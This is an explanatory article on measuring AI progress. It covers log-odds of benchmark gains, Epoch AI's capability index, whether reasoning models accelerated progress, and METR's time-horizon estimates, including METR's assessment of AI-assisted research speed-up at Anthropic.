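A gain from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 1 to 1.22, which increases the log-odds by 0.20. A gain from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, which increases the log-odds by 0.75, almost four times as much.

The same calculation works for the jumps between models. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, so the odds of a correct answer rose from 0.14 to 2.85 and the log-odds rose by 3.04. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so the odds rose from 0.79 to 6.14 and the log-odds rose by 2.06.

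| Test | Step | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 42 | 2.06 |
| MMLU | GPT-4 to o3 | 7 | 0.77 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o to o1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 | infinite |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 26 | 1.94 |
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o to o1 | 62 | 3.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 | 62 | 4.17 |

Some gains that look modest in points are substantial in log-odds. GPT-5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval, which in log-odds is nearly as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on MMLU. On MMLU itself, though, the later gains are much smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.

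The table has an infinite entry because GPT-3 solved nothing on HumanEval, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it had solved 1% of the problems, GPT-4's gain would be 5.3, and if it had solved 0.1%, the gain would be 7.6. The method is unreliable for scores near zero, where one lucky answer can change the gain more than a new generation of models does on other benchmarks. The AIME figure has the same problem to a lesser degree. Using OpenAI's other published score for GPT-4o, 9.3%, changes o1's gain to 3.3.

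Guessing also distorts the comparison, because MMLU questions have four options and random guessing scores about 25%. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-3's score to about 25% and GPT-4's to about 81%, which raises GPT-4's gain from 2.06 to 2.55. Errors in the answer key distort scores near the top of the scale, because a model loses points for correct answers.

A deeper problem is that a unit of log-odds doesn't mean the same thing on every test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* fits a separate curve to each benchmark, linking a model's general ability to its expected score, and some curves are much steeper than others. On a curve of this kind,

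log-odds = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a is the steepness. A gain in log-odds is therefore the gain in ability multiplied by a. If the AIME's curve were about 1.5 times as steep as MMLU's, o1's 3.04 and GPT-4's 2.06 would represent the same gain in ability. Log-odds correct for where on a test's scale a gain falls, but comparing gains across tests also requires the steepness of each test, which two models' scores cannot supply.

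### How release timing changes the size of a jump

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 almost three years later. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, it ran on GPT-3.5, which Obsolete describes as already almost a year behind the best available technology. Early ChatGPT users who moved to GPT-4 a few months later got all the progress since GPT-3.5 at once, whereas GPT-5's users had already had access to o1 and o3.

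The factors below compare METR's time horizons.

| Step | Months between releases | First estimates | January 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36 times | GPT-3 not retested |
| GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT to GPT-4 | about 4 | 9 times | GPT-3.5 not retested |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25 times | 61 times |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

The two long steps are similar in size, at least on the first estimates, but the two short ones differ by a factor of six. GPT-5 is a small improvement over the model it replaced, while its improvement over GPT-4 is one of the largest on record.

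On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI puts o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview in September 2024, at 137. The full o1 reached 143 that December and o3 reached 147 in April 2025. GPT-5, released eleven months after o1-mini, scored 150, so it contributed about three of the 13 points gained over that period. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it announced in December 2024, and that o3 would probably have seemed to deserve it more.

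Competitors narrowed the gap further. According to Epoch AI, models that OpenAI, xAI and Google had released in June and July 2025 scored between 145 and 147 on the ECI. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the grid puzzles, GPT-5 solved 10% and xAI's model solved 16%. In *GPT-5*, a newsletter article on the launch, Wildeford found that the model's science score was in the same range as its rivals' and that its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the existing trend.

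GPT-5 improved noticeably even over o3 on some tests. OpenAI reported that it scored 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, with a third fewer errors than o3. On SWE-bench Verified, it also used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls than o3 at high reasoning effort.

The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because non-reasoning models improved over the same period. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems, the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 solved 55% in OpenAI's tests, and GPT-5 solved 75%, according to OpenAI. Unless differences in harness account for much of the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, most of the gain on this benchmark came without reasoning training.

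Time horizons suggest a larger role for reasoning. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of five or six minutes, not much longer than GPT-4's, while o3's was about two hours. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that GPT-5 set a new record at high reasoning effort but performed near GPT-4.1's level at minimal effort, so much of its advantage over GPT-4.1 depended on reasoning at length.

### Several verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

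By September 2026, new reasoning models were being compared with older reasoning models, and the size of the improvement still depended on the measure. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "a new generation of intelligence", but on launch day it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
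|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, 3 September | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| ECI | 162 | 166 | 164 |
| ECI for software engineering | – | 164 | 167 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 40% | 59% | 52% |

Astra and Sol tied at 61 because Astra's large gains on some tests were offset by losses on others. On a test of knowledge and hallucination, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%, and its accuracy was four points higher. It also scored about 80 rating points higher on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. It did worse on other tests, including customer support for a bank and reasoning over long documents. Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol, but each task cost 75% more because OpenAI had raised the price per token to 2.5 times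 Sol's.

One day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index, and Astra moved four points ahead of Sol. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents where Astra scored 33% and Sol 28%. The next version replaced the bank support test with one on automating business workflows and moved to the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Astra's lead grew to six points. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the index, and Astra beat Sol on it by 19 points, so that test alone accounts for almost two points of the lead.

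Artificial Analysis had been planning these changes for months and said it had delayed them to keep the index stable during major launches. Dropping a test on which the leading models all score above 90% is also sensible. Still, changing the tests and their grading increased Astra's lead over Sol from zero to six points, which shows how much a composite score depends on how it is put together.

Astra's gain on the ECI is clear but moderate. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall, four points above Sol and two above Fable 5.1. Epoch AI designed the scale so that equal differences represent equal improvements, and when it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Astra's time horizon would be about 1.7 times as long as Sol's, a slightly larger step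 than GPT-5's over o3.

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores by field. Astra's record mathematics score of 170 means it did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because Astra nearly reached the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4.

OpenAI had described Astra as "state-of-the-art" in software engineering. Astra did beat Fable 5.1 by seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on the ECI's software score, 164 to 167, and on the Coding Agent Index.

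Neither lead lasted long. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 and Astra second with 57. Six models each led at least one of the index's nine tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%. Reasoning effort made a bigger difference than most releases do. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost ten times as much.

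The highest ECI score has since risen to 173, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies those two models as the leaders. The new high is seven points above Astra's score and 11 above Sol's. The gain over Sol is almost as large as the 13-point gain from o1-mini to GPT-5.

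## Combined capability scales and whether progress sped up

A combined scale can compare models released years apart, because it estimates one capability number for each model from whatever test results are available. With dozens of models on the same scale, researchers can also examine whether the pace of progress changed when reasoning models arrived, which they cannot determine by comparing only two models.

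### How a scale joins tests that models do not share

The ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, rests on an equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the earlier log-odds formula, rearranged to give the score. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

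Take an invented benchmark with α = 0.1 and D = 150:

| Capability C | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −1 | 27% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 160 | 1 | 73% |
| 180 | 3 | 95% |

The ten points of capability from 150 to 160 add 23 percentage points to the score, and the next twenty add only 22.

The same equation can link models that have no test in common, through another model that took both tests. If a model scores 73% on this benchmark, which puts its capability at 160, and 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, the harder benchmark must have a difficulty of 170. A newer model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 73% has a capability of 180. That is 40 points more than an old model that took only the easier benchmark and scored 27%.

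Real scores are noisy, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It excludes models scored on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

The zero and unit size of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, or stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match, doesn't change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

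In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. According to Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to one of the awkward choices it involves, which is how to handle perfect scores. The logistic function never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and Epoch AI has to substitute a slightly lower score. The choice matters more as the best models approach 100%.

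Old scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the scale. The values below all come from the data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Kind | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | non-reasoning | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | non-reasoning | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
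| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | reasoning | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | reasoning | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | reasoning | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | reasoning | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a speed-up among models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with a single bend to the 17 models that had set a new record on the index, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

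The evidence for the bend is decent but not overwhelming. Epoch AI calculates that the data are nearly six times as probable under a bent line as under a straight one. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports almost the same result from an earlier data set, with a bend in April 2024 and a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. Its researchers also simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and their procedure still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the scores were and how long the simulated record was. Because false detections are this common, a bend in one index is worth checking against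 other measures.

Progress was also uneven in the slower period before April 2024. In the extended data that Epoch AI built for this analysis, Google's GLaM scored 109.0 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, a pace of about 13 points a year. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 127.3 in April 2024, a gain of only 1.5 points in 13 months. Much of the contrast between 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year since then comes from those 13 months. The recent pace is only slightly faster than the pace between GLaM and GPT-4. Scores from before 2023 are uncertain, since GLaM's range runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI advises caution with them. Still, the rapid gains in 2022 are a reason not to take the ECI as proof that reasoning models brought unprecedented progress.

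In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The ten record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gained 6 points a year. The thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 gained 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points higher, at 137.3 compared with about 132.6 for the non-reasoning line on the day o1-mini came out. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

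Epoch AI uses a crude rule that counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, even GPT-4.1. Misclassifying GPT-4.1 doesn't affect either line, because the model set no record.

### Eight curves on four measures

Two straight lines might fit past scores well and still describe the trend incorrectly. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with models' scores over the following six months, then added one more observation to the fitted part and repeated the process. The candidates included a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves that grow steadily steeper. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

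Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME papers and a collection called MathArena.

On the first three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a slope two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. The result held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

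Some of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The leading curves fit past data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. If progress follows separate lines, the pace changed once and has been constant since, whereas it is still rising if progress is exponential. Most of the early work looked for a single sharp bend, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more continuous and need other methods to detect.

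WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a restricted setting that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

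The simplest explanation of the other three results is that reasoning training speeds up progress on tasks a computer can mark automatically. WeirdML, the exception, is hard to reconcile with this because it is a programming test marked that way. If its lack of acceleration is real, automatic marking isn't enough to produce a speed-up, and the tasks must also resemble those that developers train on.

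### Why the bend comes before o1

OpenAI released o1-preview five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when progress sped up. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending 24 days before the release. Taken literally, these dates mean that something other than public reasoning models started the acceleration.

Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch AI's bent line must be continuous, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then climbed faster, the best continuous line would have to steepen before then to reach the higher scores. The separate lines from the September 2026 analysis show how large this effect can be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

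The other part seems to be real. Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster in 2024. In the table above, the best non-reasoning score rises by only 0.3 points in the almost one year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. The average over both periods is 6 points a year, but in the last year non-reasoning models were gaining at more than three-quarters of the reasoning models' rate.

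These figures are rough, because GPT-4's score could lie almost anywhere between 121 and 130. The later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from the heavier reinforcement learning that developers were introducing at the time. Still, crediting the whole acceleration to reasoning training would be a mistake. Its contribution to the initial jump is better supported than its effect on the long-run slope. How much it steepened that slope is less certain, because the estimate depends on whether the comparison includes the quiet year after GPT-4.

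### Was there a second acceleration in 2026?

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, reasoning models improved at nearly the same pace in their second year as in their first. The record score rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods. There was therefore no second acceleration among the best publicly released models up to June 2026.

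Anthropic had reported signs of a speedup in April. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies a model, gave slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. A slope ratio is the rate of improvement after a suspected bend in the trend divided by the rate before it. These estimates vary so much because few models come after a bend near the end of the record, so one exceptional model can determine the slope there.

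Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later the same month, matched the established trend for reasoning models of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. It scored 155.9, which is 12.9 points above Claude Opus 4, released eleven months earlier. Opus models are smaller than Mythos, so this score does not contradict the Mythos result. It suggests that Mythos was a step up to a larger model and that Anthropic's other models were improving no faster than before.

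Evidence from the autumn is more suggestive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Extended to mid-November, the trend line from the September data reaches 168, and its 90% interval for the next record-setting model has an upper limit of about 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore near the top of that interval, though the comparison is rough because the score and the trend line come from different editions of the index, which can easily differ by a point. One such score hints at an acceleration, and a few more would make a strong case for it.

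### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

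METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Almost all of that baseline period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, so METR's doubling would be a further speedup.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its analysis of the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

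The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic's faster progress also came partly from catching up with its rivals. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9, about five points below the trend line for record-setting models. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet 4.5 and by about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. A company can speed up this much by overtaking its rivals, even if the best model in the world improves no faster than before.

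That ratio also depends heavily on which model ends the later period. It drops from 1.7 to 1.3 if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5. How to interpret the higher ratio depends on whether the Mythos family, to which Fable 5 belongs, is a one-time jump that leaves the future pace unchanged or the start of sustained faster progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He argues that the internal models in METR's data rule this out, and that adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the points quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. This intermediate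 reading seems the most plausible of the three, since a larger model and faster research could easily have arrived together. However, it rests on few points, and dprkay had to guess which family each internal model belonged to.

Outsiders cannot check most of what METR saw. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them, and it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building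 AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica. Its tentative guess is that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

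### Objections to a single capability scale

There is no independent measure of AI capability, and the spacing of ECI scores comes from the equation. On the invented benchmark above, a rise from 50% to 73% counts for ten points, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve that stretched the upper end of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration, and one that compressed the upper end could make an acceleration disappear.

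This objection doesn't undermine the jump at the start of the reasoning era. In the September 2026 data, o1-preview scored 135.8, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier scored 129.1. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot change which model scored higher, but it can change the claim that reasoning models improve "two to three times" as fast, because that is a ratio of distances on the scale.

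*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares its capability scores with METR's time horizons, which are measured in human working time, and the results give some outside support for the spacing of the scores. The scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. However, taking the logarithm is itself an assumption about spacing.

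Another complaint is that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. They want problems that today's best model fails but that look within reach, because a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest. The next generation of models then makes rapid gains on these benchmarks, whether overall progress is fast or slow.

A combined scale deals with part of this problem. If models of known capability quickly do well on a new benchmark, the fit assigns the benchmark a low difficulty instead of estimating a large jump in the models' capability. A string of saturated tests therefore doesn't prove acceleration, and it doesn't count as acceleration in the ECI. The correction works less well on the newest and hardest tests, where most scores are close to zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its difficulty estimates for those tests are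 probably too high. The fit also can't correct for missing subjects, because the index contains no information about skills that no benchmark tests.

The strongest objection is that coding and mathematics make up a large share of the tests. Epoch AI itself warns that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and which a program can mark. The index also doesn't correct for duplication, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit.

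Abilities tend to rise together, which supports using a single index. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found a second dimension in the same data, which he named "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, as Claude models do. The index is a fair summary of a model's standing across existing tests, but it is poor evidence that progress has sped up as much on work that no program can grade.

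The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark design, has also grown faster, but this could happen without any one company speeding up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic came to make up more of it. An apparent acceleration in AI capability could likewise come from a change in which developer leads.

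A last objection is that the acceleration is real but may not last. Reinforcement learning for reasoning began as a small addition to pre-training, so developers could multiply it several times over at little cost. Epoch AI's notes on training computation put o3's reinforcement learning at about 10% of its pre-training. The launch presentation for xAI's Grok 4, three months after o3's release, implied a figure of about 100%, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure was in between. Once the two stages are of similar size, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the cost of training the entire model several-fold. Gains that came from scaling up a small amount of reinforcement learning should then slow.

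This argument about costs is sound, but the slowdown it predicts should have begun to show in the eleven months after Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Over that period, the highest ECI score kept rising at about the same rate as in the year before. Either reinforcement learning could still be scaled up cheaply for longer than this argument implies, or something else drove progress as that growth ran out. If METR's guess about Anthropic is right, AI's own contribution to the research may be part of the explanation.

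## Task length and performance on real work

GPT-5's first published time horizon from METR was 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert that long. The horizon does not measure how long GPT-5 itself works, or imply that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It gathered 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning, that ranged from small decisions taking a few seconds to projects taking a day or more. It timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

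log-odds of success = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b is how much the model's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. H is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals H the log-odds are zero, which is a 50% chance of success.

Suppose model A makes 30 attempts at each of five task lengths. It succeeds 24 times on the 15-minute tasks, 20 times on the 30-minute tasks, 15 times on the one-hour tasks, 10 times on the two-hour tasks and 6 times on the four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼, halving with each doubling in length, so b is ln 2, or about 0.69. The curve crosses 50% at one hour and 80% at 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, so METR has to find the curve that fits them best.

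Now add a better model B, with the same slope and a horizon of four hours.

| Human time | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 89% | 22 points |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 2 hours | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

B looks slightly better than A on a test of 15-minute tasks and twice as good on a test of two-hour tasks. B's horizon is four times as long as A's in either case. That is two doublings, so if B came out 14 months after A, the doubling time is seven months. Doubling times can be compared across generations in a way that percentage scores can't, because a percentage gain depends on which tasks the test contains, while a horizon can keep doubling for as long as someone can supply harder tasks.

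The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which was generally true in 2025. METR's post of the same title (2025) reported that models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than about four minutes and rarely succeeded on those that took more than about four hours. METR attributed this to AI agents having more trouble stringing together many actions than performing any single one.

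A simplified calculation shows how this could produce steady doublings. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without one. If better training halves the chance of a mistake, it can complete 138 steps with the same odds. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, even though its success rate per step barely changes. Real success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the risk per step were constant, it would be nearly a third.

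### The record since GPT-3

| Model | Released | First estimate | Later estimate | Interval for the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
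| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The later estimates come from the larger set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It grew faster in the later years, and the difference was greater on the larger task set.

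| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models older than GPT-4. The other rows change because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Revising the tasks alone therefore made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster.

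By the spring of 2026 the January tasks were too easy as well. METR published a new version on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

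A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold if it doubles every seven months. The new 3.6-month figure also fits the old tasks reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every four months between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, though the two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks.

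### Did reasoning models bend the line?

Task horizons began growing faster at some point between March 2023 and February 2026. If GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 had followed the old trend of doubling every seven months, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of just under two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is 5.3 hours. Starting from METR's older, higher estimate for GPT-4 raises the prediction only to 2.8 hours.

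It is harder to say when growth in horizons sped up, or by how much. Horizons, like ECI scores, barely rose in the year or so after GPT-4. They doubled every three months between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, but every four and a half months if measured from GPT-4. The faster rate leaves out the slow year, so using it credits reasoning models with making up for that year.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, but below and above that range it rises much as METR assumes. A model that can handle three-minute tasks therefore needs only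 a small improvement to handle 30-minute tasks, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, although both steps are tenfold.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both within the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it. A fairly small improvement in ability could have moved models past it and looked like a burst of progress, just as developers were switching to reasoning models.

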